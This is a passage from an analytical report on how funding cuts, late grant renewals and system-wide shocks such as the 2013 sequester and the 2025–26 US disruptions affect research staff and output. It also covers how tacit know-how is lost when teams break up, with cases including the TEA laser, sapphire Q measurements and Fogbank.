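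Winners in the study by Bol and his colleagues kept their financial advantage, while NIH applicants who narrowly missed out but stayed in the system caught up with winners' funding after five years. The two results are compatible if people who stop applying account for much of the lasting gap. A 2026 British study, *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes*, likewise found that winners of early-career awards later raised more research income than unsuccessful applicants. It found no other difference in academic output overall, although women who won awards gained more citations and influence than women who did not.

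### How much difference other money makes

*The Impact of Research Grant Funding on Scientific Productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) found that winning an NIH grant led to only about one additional paper over the next five years. The study compared applicants on either side of the funding cut-off, using NIH records that *The Effects of Research & Development Funding on Scientific Productivity* describes as covering all training and standard grant proposals from 1980 to 2000. The increase was about 7% for R01 winners and 20% for winners of postdoctoral fellowships, who published less to begin with.

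Jacob and Lefgren suggest that unsuccessful applicants may turn to other funders. If so, the study compares scientists who have an NIH grant with scientists who mostly have some other grant, and we can learn little from its result about a lab with no money at all. Suppose a funded lab publishes 15 papers in five years and an unfunded one publishes 5. If nine out of ten unsuccessful applicants find equivalent money elsewhere, the group will average 14 papers, and the NIH grant will seem to add only one paper even though funding adds ten.

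Wang and colleagues looked for this replacement money and found little of it outside NIH. The narrow winners received more from the National Science Foundation in the first five years, and the near-missers received no more than the winners from other agencies. An R01 was worth $1.3 million on average over five years, yet near-missers received only $290,000 less per person from NIH in that time. This implies that many of those who stayed soon won another NIH grant.

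This helps to explain why studies of output and studies of staff seem to disagree. An investigator who replaces a lost grant within a year or two may publish almost as much over five or ten years as they would have otherwise, and papers already in preparation will appear during the gap. Tham's estimates were too imprecise to show whether interruptions affected publications. Payroll records reveal much more because they change every month.

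A second grant protects a lab well when a renewal is late. Tham compared interrupted and uninterrupted labs from a year before the grant expired to a year after. Among labs with one R01, monthly spending from NIH grants was 33% lower on average over the two years if the renewal was late, and 96% lower at the worst point. Interrupted labs began to fall behind about three months before the grant expired, perhaps partly because labs that knew their renewal was safe had begun to spend the new money early. They needed about nine months after expiry to catch up. In labs with several R01s, total spending remained stable through the funding gap, although the number of employees fell somewhat. Employees connected to more than one R01 were also much less likely to drop off the grant payroll, and in some occupations there was no decline.

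Tham compared late labs with on-time labs that had a similar number of grants, and the most direct explanation for the protection is that an investigator with several grants can pay a postdoc from one while waiting for another. Some of the protection may still come from reputation, because labs with several grants are probably larger and better known than labs with one, and their universities may try harder to help them.

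Staff in labs with one grant usually find some support too. At the worst point, these labs spent almost nothing from their NIH grants, yet only about 3% of staff left US employment because of a funding gap. The rest must have had other income, such as university money, a teaching post, another lab's grant or a job outside research. These alternatives keep people employed, but the team may still break up. A university administrator told Tham that internal money is generally harder to get for staff than for other costs.

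An alternative also has to come soon enough. Raptis and colleagues describe a NASA grant for early-career researchers who study the Sun and its effects on space. NASA funded 13 of 47 proposals in 2022, but only 5 of 88 in 2024. It doesn't hold the competition every year, and applicants must be within ten years of their doctorate, so someone who narrowly misses may be ineligible by the next round. If that person's salary depends on grants, they may not get the chance to be among the survivors who do better later.

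A second R01 protects a lab well against one late renewal. It is less reliable in a year like 2025, when NIH awarded 24% fewer R01s according to ITIF's *US brain drain threatens scientific and biopharmaceutical leadership* (2025), because both grants come from NIH and the lab's other grant is then at risk too.

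## What happens when cuts or freezes hit a whole research system?

When many labs lose money together, their staff compete for the same jobs while fewer labs are hiring. Suppose, for illustration, that a region has 100 labs with seven people each, and the labs plan to hire 40 people over the next few months. If one lab closes, its seven people can choose among 40 openings. If 20 labs close and the rest cut their openings to 20 in total, 140 people compete for them, and at least 120 must move away, change occupation or wait.

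Replacement money also runs short, because thousands of scientists apply to the same foundations and the universities have lost income themselves. But legislatures, courts and donors may respond to a system-wide shock in ways they never would for a single lab. For example, some universities and foundations have set up emergency funds since 2025.

System-wide shocks are also harder to study. Tham and colleagues could compare labs that NIH paid late with labs it paid on time, but a shock that hits nearly every lab leaves few unaffected ones to compare. Most of the evidence therefore comes from surveys and from counts taken before and after the shock. The damage per lab is probably greater than studies of single grants suggest, but nobody knows by how much.

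Sometimes the total budget falls, as it did in the United States in 2013. Since 2025, Congress has kept the total almost unchanged, but agencies have cancelled, frozen and delayed grants.

### The 2013 sequester

The sequester was an automatic cut across many US federal programmes. A 2011 law set it up as a threat to make Congress agree on a plan to reduce the deficit. Congress did not agree, and on 1 March 2013, five months into the fiscal year, President Obama signed the order the law required.

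NIH's *Fact sheet* (2013) puts the agency's loss at 5% of its budget, or $1.55 billion. NIH had to spread the cut evenly across its institutes and centres, so it could not spare fields where lost expertise would be hardest to replace. Managers within each institute could decide how much to take from existing grants and how much from new ones. On average they cut existing research grants by 4.7%, generally without shortening them. By NIH's reckoning, its own laboratories had to absorb a full year's cut in less than half a year, because the cut also applied to spending since the previous October.

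NIH also made fewer new awards. Its fact sheet estimated a drop of about 640 research project grants, but Sally Rockey counted a drop of 722, or 8%, in a post that Edge for Scholars republished. The table's 2014 figures come from Boise State University (2015), and the 2013 number of applications is calculated from the number of awards and the success rate.

| Fiscal year | Applications | Awards | Success rate |
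|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 51,313 | 9,032 | 17.6% |
| 2013 | about 49,500 | 8,310 | 16.8% |
| 2014 | 51,073 | 9,241 | 18.1% |

The success rate fell by less than one percentage point, partly because fewer people applied. If applications had stayed at their 2012 level, the rate would have been 16.2%. Success rates are a poor guide to the damage from a cut because each scientist who gives up applying raises the rate.

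Awards recovered within a year, and NIH made more in 2014 than in 2012. Congress had restored some of the money, and NIH probably also had fewer ongoing grants to fund because it had started fewer in 2013. A lab with a good proposal therefore had better odds in 2014 than in 2013, but only if it could keep going for another year.

The budget took longer to recover. The Fogarty International Center, NIH's centre for global health, warned that further automatic cuts would follow every year through 2021 unless Congress acted, which it did in January 2014. NIGMS, the NIH institute that funds basic biomedical research, received 2.9% more in 2014 than in 2013, according to its *Funding Trends and Factors Affecting Success Rate* (2014). But NIH as a whole still had less in 2015 than before the sequester. If $1.55 billion was 5% of its budget, it had about $31 billion before the cut, and the Congressional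 Research Service's *The National Institutes of Health (NIH)* gives its 2015 budget as $30.3 billion. Increases of more than 5% a year began in 2016, so NIH took about three years to regain its earlier budget in cash terms.

Sekar and Angert (2026), in *National Institutes of Health (NIH) Funding*, adjust the NIH budget for the rising cost of biomedical research. By that measure, NIH's purchasing power peaked in 2003, fell fairly steadily for more than a decade, and then grew from 2016 to 2023. The 2026 budget is still 10.3% below the peak. The sequester was a sharp drop during this long decline, so its effects are hard to isolate.

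### Who left after the sequester?

Very little of the evidence on the sequester measures whether anyone left research. The closest thing to a count came from Jeremy Berg, then president of the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology, who told HuffPost that the number of investigators with standard NIH research grants fell from 26,362 in 2012 to 25,361 in 2013. That drop of 1,001, or 3.8%, followed a drop of 150 the year before.

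An investigator who loses NIH funding hasn't necessarily left science. Some of the 1,001 had other grants, some could get bridge funding from their universities, and some had probably retired. Berg said it would take a year or two to learn how many reappeared. His count also leaves out the people the investigators employed. The single-grant labs that Tham and colleagues studied had about seven people each, so if the 1,001 labs were similar, roughly 6,000 other people had to worry about their pay.

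The American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology and 15 other societies surveyed scientists online in June and July 2013 and received 3,700 responses. *Nondefense Discretionary Science 2013 Survey* (2013) reports that 55% had a colleague who had lost a job or expected to lose one soon, and 53% had turned away promising young researchers. Eighteen percent were considering moving abroad to continue their careers. Two-thirds had less grant money than in 2010, but only 2% had received money from their own institution to make up for lost grants.

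These percentages are a poor guide to how many people left. Several questions combined actual losses with expected ones, and two respondents could report the same colleague. The comparison with 2010 covers the end of the stimulus as well as the sequester. One of the main figures, 46%, is also ambiguous. In the bullet points, it is the share of respondents who had laid off scientists or expected to, but in the accompanying text, nearly half had lost their own jobs or expected to. The societies wanted Congress to restore the money, and scientists with bad news had more reason to respond. Even so, the 2% figure suggests that universities replaced very little of what their scientists lost.

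Economists have measured departures from universities after an older and much deeper cut. The US Department of Defense was one of the largest funders of university research until 1970, and the most important in the physical sciences and engineering. Under political pressure, it cut this funding by nearly two-thirds by the mid-1970s and never fully restored it. Gross, Sampat and Zhang (2026), in *Retreating from Science*, found that early-career scientists with military funding in 1970 were more likely than their peers to leave universities, and that many went to industry. Universities also trained fewer doctoral students and produced less research. Some who left became more likely to patent, but overall the cuts seem to have reduced science-based innovation in the affected technologies.

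The case shows that a large cut can drive scientists out of universities, but not what happens when the money returns after a year or two.

### When a field's money disappears and comes back

In *Cutting the Innovation Engine* (2023), Babina, He and colleagues studied cuts large enough to disrupt a whole field but narrow enough to leave other fields for comparison. They used 2001 to 2017 data on 22 universities from UMETRICS, the database of university payments that Tham and colleagues also used, and linked the people in it to tax records, patents and biomedical papers.

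Many US government research programmes cover a narrow area such as cardiovascular disease. Babina and colleagues looked for programmes whose funding fell by at least 40% in a single year and later returned to its earlier level. They excluded programmes whose funding had changed by more than 30% in either of the two years before the fall. They found 61 such programmes and compared them with 210 that never had a one-year drop of more than 40%. They counted researchers as affected if more than half of their funding had come from one of the 61 programmes before the cut. This produced 1,300 affected researchers and 16,700 others.

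The conditions are meant to exclude fields that lost money because their science had become less promising, since those fields would have produced less anyway. A brief drop followed by a full recovery is more likely to have a political cause. Agencies sometimes cut a programme for a year because Congress has unexpectedly left them short of money. Babina and colleagues also checked companies in the corresponding industries for the immediate change they would have expected if the technology had stalled, and found none.

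In simplified form, their equation for person *i* in year *t* is

*y*(*i*, *t*) = *β* × Post(*i*, *t*) + fixed effects + error

where *y* is an outcome such as the number of papers. Post equals 1 for affected researchers in the years after the cut and 0 otherwise, so *β* is the estimated effect of the cut. The fixed effects remove lasting differences between lead investigators, along with anything that changes for a whole university department in a given year.

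The average programme lost about half of its money and regained it in less than three years. But its researchers' federal funding fell by 28% on average after the cut and stayed low for years after the programme's budget recovered. The decline came from researchers who had no recent award when the cut came. Those with a recent award could use it to keep working until the programme recovered, which is good evidence that having plenty of time left on an award protects researchers from a temporary cut.

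| Outcome for each researcher | Average | Effect of the cut | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers a year | 0.302 | −0.047 | −15% |
| Basic research papers a year | 0.085 | −0.022 | −26% |
| Papers a year that patents later cite | 0.043 | +0.012 | +29% |
| Chance of a patent in a given year | 0.23% | +0.26 points | roughly doubled |
| Chance of working at a brand-new high-tech company in a given year | 0.23% | −0.18 points | about −80% |
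| Chance of working at a university | 50% | about −15 points | about −30% |

Private money seems to explain why the affected researchers produced fewer papers but more patents. In fields with any private funding, their private funding rose by 29%. Companies that pay for university research usually want rights to the results, whereas federal grants leave researchers free to publish them or start their own businesses. The extra patents were mostly of lower quality, judging by citations from later patents, and more of them belonged to companies. The drop in papers was mostly in those that reported basic research, appeared in leading journals, or were highly cited. Some research capacity survived the cuts but moved to other work.

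The fall in university employment suggests that many people left academia. It is much larger than the three-percentage-point effect that Tham and colleagues found for a late grant, but the two figures measure different things. Someone who moves from a university to an American company counts as a departure in Babina and colleagues' study but as employed in Tham and colleagues'. Babina and colleagues also found no significant change in wages, whereas wages fell 20% after a late grant. Higher pay in industry may have offset other people's losses, though the wage data alone can't confirm this.

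The table's 80% drop in work at new high-tech companies rests on very few cases, because 1,300 researchers would produce only about three a year at the average rate. The decline in total papers is also noisy from year to year, but the declines in highly cited papers and papers in leading journals are clearer. The publication data cover only biomedicine.

These estimates are hard to apply to a whole research system. Real system-wide cuts are usually much shallower than 40%, and the sequester took only 5%. But a cut of the same depth would probably do more damage if it hit every field at once, because other money would be harder to find. Federal sources supplied about 80% of the researchers' funding, so a 28% fall in federal money would have reduced their total by about 22% if nothing had replaced it. Their total fell by 14%, so other sources made up roughly a third of the loss. Companies could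 do this while one field was short of money, but they would struggle to do it for every field in the same year.

Policymakers have sometimes relied on this kind of replacement. When the US military's research agency cut its funding for university computer science from $214 million to $123 million in 2004, the government cited growing corporate funding as one reason. If Babina and colleagues are right, corporate money can keep some computer scientists at work, but it will probably pay for less of the open, basic research that federal money supported.

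### The disruption since 2025

Since early 2025, the amount Congress approves has been a poor guide to what labs receive.

The second Trump administration tried several ways of cutting research money, with mixed success. The table is based mainly on *The Cost of the Trump Administration’s Attacks on Research Funding* (2026) by the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that is highly critical of the cuts.

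| Action | Size | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on federal grants, January 2025 | All federal financial assistance | An appeals court largely upheld an order against it in March 2026 |
| Cap on NIH payments for indirect costs, such as buildings and administration, February 2025 | About $4 billion | Courts blocked it, and the administration dropped the case and turned to Congress |
| Cancelled and frozen NIH and NSF grants, 2025 | Over $3 billion | About $1.4 billion was still frozen or cancelled at the start of 2026 |
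| Budget request for 2026 | 22% less for research across all agencies | Congress rejected most of the cuts and raised NIH's budget |

Some court victories came too late to save the research. The Supreme Court let the administration proceed with more than $750 million of NIH cancellations while the lawsuits continued. Cancelled grants interrupted 383 clinical trials, about one in 30 of those NIH was funding. Around 74,000 patients may have faced uncertainty or lost access to treatment. Arati Prabhakar, a former White House science adviser, told the Brennan Center that interruptions had invalidated years of data.

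Delays affected many more labs than cancellations did. By mid-2025, NIH had paid out over 40% less in new and competitively renewed grants than it had by the same date a year earlier, according to Azoulay and colleagues. NIH caught up on most of its spending by the end of the fiscal year in September, but it funded about 3,500 fewer grants than its annual average over the previous decade. One reason was a new policy of paying the full multi-year cost of many grants up front, which left less money for other applicants. At the National Cancer Institute, the success rate fell from about one in ten to one in 25.

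The 2013 sequester cut NIH's budget by 5% and led to 722 fewer awards. In 2025, total spending was almost unchanged, but the shortfall in awards was nearly five times as large. The ratio is approximate because the two figures use different baselines and may count slightly different grants, but the comparison still shows why scientists could face a severe shortage of grants in a year when the budget looked stable.

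On 1 October 2025 the US government shut down for 43 days because Congress had not passed a budget. Research agencies stopped most proposal reviews and made few new awards. Schedules were already slipping at some agencies. Raptis and colleagues report that NASA had issued its main annual call for research proposals months late in 2025, and later replaced several deadlines with "TBD" before setting new dates.

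Congress passed budgets in early 2026 that largely restored research funding, but agencies were slow to hand it out. NIH's awards were still far behind schedule in May. The National Science Foundation (NSF) was making grants very slowly, according to the Brennan Center, and in April the administration removed every member of the board that oversees the agency. NSF also closed its social science directorate that month, apparently to match the president's budget proposal for fiscal year 2027, which Congress had not yet debated. The proposal would cut NIH by 13% and NSF by 55%.

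The disruption continued into late 2026. Kim (2026), in *Under Trump, NIH funding disruptions have evolved. Here's what the numbers show*, reported in September that NIH's total budget “masks deeper disruptions”. In November, Sundstrom, Olivant and Brewe (2026), in *Existential dread*, described continuing payment delays and repeated reorganisations of agency staff. NASA was still working to a shifted schedule. Researchers therefore had to plan around late calls for proposals and slow awards, even though Congress had rejected most of the cuts they had feared a year earlier.

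### What young scientists planned to do

The best-known evidence on how scientists reacted comes from a March 2025 survey by Azoulay and colleagues, published in June 2026. When the first cuts arrived, they were already studying how biomedical labs are run and had compiled a list of 2,466 labs and 13,240 doctoral students and postdocs for that project. They sent these people a short questionnaire, and 916 of them, from 770 labs at 134 institutions, completed it.

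The questionnaire asked how likely people were to stay in academia and in the United States, and how satisfied they were with having pursued a doctorate in science. Respondents answered each question for the present and for six months earlier. Between the two, the share likely to stay in academia fell by 22 points, the share likely to stay in the country by 21 points, and the share satisfied with having pursued a doctorate by 16 points.

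Azoulay and colleagues had built the list for another purpose, so it did not favour people with complaints about science policy. But more than nine in ten people did not respond, and those who did may have been more worried than the rest, which no one can check. The two groups were similar in career stage and in the share with a foreign undergraduate degree, but 40% of those who responded were women, compared with 31% of those who did not.

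Memory errors could also exaggerate the drop in satisfaction, because someone who is unhappy today may remember last autumn as better than it was. Azoulay and colleagues could compare memories with earlier answers for 262 respondents, who had answered the satisfaction question in telephone interviews before the end of 2024. That check doesn't cover the questions about leaving academia or the country, which matter more for research capacity.

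Some of the 21-point fall in the share likely to stay in the country is probably a response to immigration policy, so a shortage of grants alone might have produced a smaller fall. In early 2025 the government was revoking student visas and suspending visa interviews, and about two in five respondents had earned their first degrees abroad.

In March 2025, people were reacting largely to uncertainty, because most of the year's late awards, the 2026 budget request and the shutdown were still to come. Their intentions may have hardened since then, or softened after Congress rejected the cuts. Azoulay and colleagues point out that scientific leaders have previously predicted crises that never fully arrived.

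Later surveys in other fields describe similar worries, but each has its own bias:

- **Ecology, evolution and marine science.** The American Society of Naturalists and other societies sent more than 36,000 emails in June 2026 and obtained 977 usable responses, fewer than 3%. Funding freezes had affected 47% of respondents, and budget cuts had affected 54%.
- **Physics.** Sundstrom and colleagues questioned 54 associate professors, 96 graduate students and postdocs, and 104 undergraduates between July 2025 and January 2026. More than half of each group reported harm to their research. Nearly everyone whom they approached among the professors responded, but all of these professors held a grant from one private foundation. The students and postdocs were attending conferences for women and gender minorities.
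- **Astrobiology.** Dzurilla, Rizzo and colleagues (2026), in *The Early Career Astrobiology Workforce Under Strain*, analysed responses from 142 people, mostly early in their careers. More than half of the doctoral students, postdocs and junior scientists were unsure about staying in academia or did not plan to. Most junior faculty did plan to stay, but there were only seven of them.
- **Space physics.** In a survey from summer 2025 that Raptis and colleagues describe, more than half of the early-career respondents in North America wanted to stay in the field but feared that a lack of funding could force them out.

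The physics professors were more negative than the students, even though their private grants are worth up to $1.3 million over five years. One of them had two other awards suspended in March 2025 and expected to lose up to 18 months of funding on each. A large private grant can keep a lab open without replacing everything the lab has lost.

These surveys cannot establish how many researchers will leave, but they all found that early-career researchers have become much less confident about their prospects. This loss of confidence can damage a field even if most of them stay. For example, a student who expects no job in the field may choose a different doctorate.

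### Jobs lost and people gone

Lost jobs are stronger evidence than intentions, but researchers have counted them poorly. The Brennan Center reports that some universities have laid off hundreds of employees and paused faculty hiring. Respondents to the American Society of Naturalists survey described lost jobs and withdrawn offers but didn't give numbers that could be added up. Some of the people laid off have probably found work in other labs, even if fewer labs were hiring.

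The clearest data on departures concern government scientists. Dzurilla and colleagues cite an analysis of employment records by the journal *Science*, which found that 10,109 people with doctorates in science, technology or health fields left federal service in a single year, 14% of all such employees at the end of 2024. At 14 research agencies, departures outnumbered hires by 11 to 1, for a net loss of 4,224 people with doctorates. These figures imply about 4,650 departures and 420 hires.

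This is a large loss of expertise, and it affects university researchers too, because federal scientists run grant programmes and work with outside labs. But it doesn't show what happens when grants stop, because the administration was cutting the federal workforce directly. Some of those who left would have retired anyway (23% of NASA's employees were already eligible before the cuts), and some may have continued their research elsewhere.

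Evidence on emigration is thinner. The Brennan Center cites a study in which American scientists submitted 32% more applications for jobs abroad than in the same period a year earlier, but applications don't show how many scientists left. It also reports that 85 rising and established scientists moved from the United States to China within a year. That is a tiny number compared with the tens of thousands of investigators NIH funds, and a list of notable people leaves out the postdocs and technicians who are most exposed to a funding gap.

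Reliable figures for university staff may be years away. Tham and colleagues needed tax and census records to find out who had left, and Babina and colleagues published results in 2023 from data that ended in 2017. With a similar delay, the first careful estimates for 2025 would appear in the early 2030s. Azoulay and colleagues argue that by the time such data show who has left, governments will have much less chance of bringing them back. This is a good reason to take the surveys seriously despite their flaws, although a funder who acts on them now will probably spend some money on people who would have stayed anyway.

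## What knowledge is lost when teams break up, and does it come back?

Researchers who leave a lab take know-how with them, and some of it may exist nowhere else. Harry Collins, a sociologist who began studying physicists in the early 1970s, gives a small example in the Physics Today interview *Harry Collins on acquiring and using scientific knowledge*. One type of laser needs a big, heavy capacitor, a device that stores electric charge. A physicist working only from the circuit diagram puts the capacitor on the bench, which makes the lead to the laser's top electrode too long for the laser to work. Someone who has visited a lab with a working laser builds a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode. The diagram is accurate but doesn't show that the distance matters.

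### Tacit knowledge and knowledge that is merely unwritten

The physical chemist Michael Polanyi introduced the idea of tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust, and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2000) defines it as knowledge or abilities that scientists can pass on through personal contact but haven't set out, or can't set out, in formulae, diagrams or instructions. This includes knowledge that its owner could easily write down but hasn't, as well as knowledge that its owner can't describe or doesn't know they have. The paper divides tacit knowledge into five kinds.

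| Kind | Why documents lack it | Could someone write it down? |
|---|---|---|
| Concealed | Scientists keep a trick to themselves, or a journal has no space for it | Yes, if they are willing |
| Mismatched salience | The expert doesn't realise what a newcomer needs to hear, and the newcomer doesn't know what to ask | Yes, once someone asks the right question |
| Ostensive | Words and pictures can't convey what an expert can show by pointing | Not adequately |
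| Unrecognised | The expert does something important without realising that it matters | Only after someone discovers that it matters |
| Uncognizable | People can do something without knowing how, such as speaking their native language | Not at present, and perhaps never |

Stradivari's apprentices learned to use his varnish, for example, but according to Collins, no one recognised why its properties were important until around 2000.

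A team with three months' notice that its grant will end can write down its tricks and answer questions from whoever takes over, but it can't write down things it does without realizing. Some tacit knowledge becomes explicit as a science matures, and some becomes unnecessary when a company sells a machine that does the job, but a young field has had little time for either to happen.

### The laser that no one built from the papers

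The laser in Collins's example is the TEA laser, a powerful gas laser that a Canadian defence laboratory announced in 1970. *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974) traces how the skill of building it reached Britain. In 1971 Collins found seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to, by asking each for the names of others. He interviewed their staff and later visited the North American laboratories that had helped them. Because a laser either works or doesn't, he could tell whether a laboratory had acquired the knowledge.

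No one Collins spoke to had built a working TEA laser from written sources alone, even with unpublished reports, although several had tried. The laboratories that succeeded had learned from another laboratory that had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or people who moved between them. Of the 12 links he mapped, four involved someone working at the other laboratory for a longer period. The device was cheap and fairly simple, and a person who had built the basic version could build another in a few days.

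Secrecy was part of the problem. A scientist at the Canadian laboratory told Collins that an article was “never enough to enable anyone else to do it”. Some laboratories answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

Even experts who wanted to help did not always know what mattered. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the shape had to be very precise. Another laboratory found the machining impossibly difficult. A third filed its electrodes roughly to shape, a fourth used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. Collins estimated that better cooperation between British laboratories could have saved perhaps six months and £2,000 on this problem.

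Scientists twice tried to learn how to build a TEA laser from someone who had all the details but had never built one, and they failed both times. If this is typical, an administrator with a complete set of files can't replace a departed team.

Collins acknowledges that he chose a field where tacit knowledge was likely to be important and easy to see. The TEA laser was a physical device, and so new that few people had learned the necessary skills as students. Better documents may also help more than his results suggest. One later article included scale drawings and part numbers, and an American laboratory was trying to follow it when Collins wrote. The laboratory's staff still telephoned the authors first, and changed their electrode material as a result.

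### Twenty years to repeat a measurement

Collins's later case shows how long knowledge can take to spread when contact is limited. A crystal's quality factor, or Q, measures how slowly its vibrations die away. For about 20 years, physicists at Moscow State University had reported Q values of up to 4 × 10⁸ for sapphire at room temperature. Until 1999, no one outside Moscow had measured more than about 5 × 10⁷, an eighth as much.

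In 1998 a team from Glasgow spent a week in Moscow, and a Moscow physicist then spent a week in Glasgow, but the team still couldn't get a high reading. The physicist returned for another week in June 1999, and they measured more than 10⁸. By September a member of the Glasgow team had repeated the measurement at Stanford without a Russian colleague, so the team could now teach the skill to others.

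The team leader told Collins that they had mainly learned patience. They had tended to accept a value after a morning of similar results, but their visitor kept making tiny adjustments for days. The visitor also made each attempt faster by using a weaker vacuum for trial runs and hanging the crystal from a much shorter thread. No one in Glasgow had known to ask about any of this, though it was not hard to explain.

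A few days in Moscow also convinced the Glasgow team that the Russians' high values were real, and they kept trying through months of failure. A group that inherits a project from people it has never met may reasonably give up sooner.

### Relearning how to make Fogbank

In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) use historical records and weapons designers' recollections to argue that tacit knowledge is crucial to designing nuclear weapons. If design stopped and no new generation learned from the old one, the weapons would be "uninvented" in an important but qualified sense, and developing them again would be partly like inventing them for the first time. In The Independent, they write that physicists on the original bomb project expected the design work to be easy once they had the plutonium or enriched uranium. Los Alamos,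 the design laboratory, ended up needing several thousand staff, many of them for engineering tasks that the physicists had underestimated.

Some supporters of nuclear disarmament would welcome the loss of tacit knowledge. Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, counts it among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

The United States had to relearn how to make Fogbank, a classified material used in some of its nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the warheads, began a programme to refurbish the W76 warhead and needed to make Fogbank again. According to a 2009 report by the Government Accountability Office, NNSA had kept few records when it made the material in the 1980s, and almost all the experts had since retired or left. The production plant had closed in the 1990s, and only a small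 pilot plant remained.

NNSA knew this was one of the greatest risks to the programme. It planned to relearn the process in the pilot plant, build a new plant early enough to allow two years of practice, and develop a substitute material in case both failed. But after 2003 it moved the pilot plant's money to programmes with higher priority at the time, and resumed funding only in 2004. The new plant opened about a year late, which left half the planned time for practice.

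NNSA learned from the pilot work that certain techniques significantly affected the quality of Fogbank. Presumably the old records did not explain this, and the original workers may have used the right techniques without knowing how much they mattered. NNSA spent $69 million to address Fogbank production problems, and the first refurbished warhead was completed in September 2008, a year late.

The agency disputed part of this account. In a statement reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it denied forgetting the recipe and said that any new plant for such a complex material would have had difficulties, but it accepted that losing experienced staff had complicated the work. The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes a 2009 article in a journal from Los Alamos, one of the agency's own laboratories, according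 to which the agency had lost virtually all its institutional knowledge of how to make Fogbank.

The $69 million reflects other problems besides lost knowledge. The site had not built a new manufacturing plant in 30 years, and NNSA and its contractor disagreed about safety rules. These problems would have caused delays even if every original worker had stayed. NNSA did recover the knowledge. It has produced Fogbank successfully since spring 2008 and considers it at least as good as the original.

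### How quickly organisations forget

Factories that repeat the same task give economists a way to measure forgetting. The simplest theory of learning predicts that the cost of making each unit falls as a company's total past production grows. Benkard, in *Learning and Forgetting*, found that data on aircraft production contradicted this theory. They fitted a model in which experience also depreciates over time. In simplified form, experience in month *t* is

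*E*(*t*) = *δ* × *E*(*t* − 1) + *q*(*t* − 1)

where *q* is the number of aircraft built in a month and *δ* is the share of experience that survives from one month to the next. If *δ* is 1, the company forgets nothing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *δ* is 0.97 and production stops for a year. The company then keeps 0.97¹², or 69%, of its experience. If every doubling of experience cuts the cost of an aircraft by 20%, the first aircraft after the restart will cost about 12% more than the last one before the stop.

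Benkard also found that only part of a company's experience carried over from one generation of an aircraft to the next. A research group's know-how would therefore probably lose some of its value even with secure funding, because its field moves on. But research is less repetitive than building aircraft, so we can infer little from these results about how fast a laboratory loses know-how.

### What colleagues lose when one person dies

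Economists can use sudden deaths to measure how much a researcher contributed to colleagues' work. People usually stop working together because of something, such as a quarrel or a failed project, that may also affect their later work. An unexpected death usually has nothing to do with how well the collaboration was going.

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2008), in *Superstar Extinction*, studied 112 eminent life scientists who died suddenly between 1979 and 2003, at an average age of 57. (Azoulay later worked on the March 2025 survey of young biomedical researchers.) They followed 5,267 co-authors on the faculties of US medical schools, and compared most of them with similar scientists whose eminent co-authors had not died. They weighted each paper by how often other articles cited its journal. Their model, simplified, is

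expected output = exp(*β* × After + other factors)

where After is 0 until the death and 1 from the following year. The other factors include the co-author's career age, the calendar year and everything permanent about the pair. The percentage change in output is exp(*β*) − 1, so a *β* of −0.086 means a fall of 8.2%.

After a star scientist died, co-authors' output fell by an estimated 5 to 8%. The fall was smaller, but still statistically significant, when Azoulay and colleagues left out papers written with the star. It took three or four years to become statistically significant, and the co-authors did not recover. The average star in the data had 47 co-authors, so if they were all equally productive, their combined loss would equal the output of two to four people, in addition to whatever the star would have produced.

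Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, studied more ordinary careers, using US tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They paired each one with a living inventor of the same age and number of patent applications, and compared the two inventors' former partners, in groups of about 14,000 and 13,000 people. Eight years after the death, the bereaved partners earned 4% less than they otherwise would have, and their patents, weighted by citations, were down 15%.

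The losses grew gradually, mainly in technologies where inventing takes a long time. Jaravel and colleagues explain this with a simple model in which an inventor's success rate falls to a fraction of its former level on the day the partner dies. Projects that the two had already started still produce patents and income for a while, so both decline more slowly than the inventor's ability to produce them. This is a reason to distrust reassuring publication counts soon after a funding shock.

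The two studies disagree about why colleagues suffer:

- **Life scientists.** Co-authors who worked on closely related topics lost more, while those who had worked closely or recently with the star did not lose significantly more than the rest. On average, the last joint paper was already nine years old. Azoulay and colleagues conclude that the star had been an irreplaceable source of ideas.
- **Inventors.** Close partners lost the most, and most of the fall consisted of patents that the two could no longer produce together. Inventors who had merely cited the person who died were not significantly affected.

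Each explanation may be right for the people studied. Medical school faculty often run their own labs and exchange ideas across institutions, while inventors tend to work in small, stable teams. A research field can contain both kinds of relationship, and losing a leading figure would then do both kinds of damage.

Jaravel and colleagues also found more support for the idea that partners become more productive together with experience than for the idea that some pairs suit each other from the start. They call the result team-specific capital, meaning skills and knowledge useful only within a particular working relationship. A funder can pay for two replacements of equal talent, but they will need time to learn to work together.

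Other inventors at the same company patented slightly more and were slightly more likely to be employed afterwards, perhaps because the death opened up promotions and freed resources. This is good evidence that organisations can absorb the loss of one person.

### Which losses faded and which lasted

Waldinger compared the effects of dismissing scientists and bombing buildings in Germany and found lasting damage only from the loss of people. Dismissing star scientists reduced output much more because stars are key to attracting other successful scientists, which helps explain why the damage lasted. Germany lost the people it dismissed and some of those who would have come to work with them. An earlier study of the same dismissals, cited by Jaravel and colleagues, found that losing a co-author of average quality cut a researcher's publications by 13% in physics and 16.5% in chemistry.

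The ability to make Fogbank and the ability to repeat the sapphire measurement both came back, while the losses in the studies of deaths and dismissals did not fade during the periods studied. Part of the difference is that the first two cases concern whether anyone can do a task again, while the studies of deaths measure whether particular colleagues regain their former output. A field can recover an ability through newcomers even if the people who lost a partner never catch up.

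The cases that ended well also had a clear target and someone determined to reach it. NNSA knew what Fogbank had to do and had a warhead programme that needed it, and the Glasgow physicists knew which number to aim for. Glasgow could also consult a living expert. Know-how probably returns faster under these conditions, but this is an inference from a few cases, and historians are less likely to hear about skills that no one tried to recover.

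### Deaths and dismissals are not funding cuts

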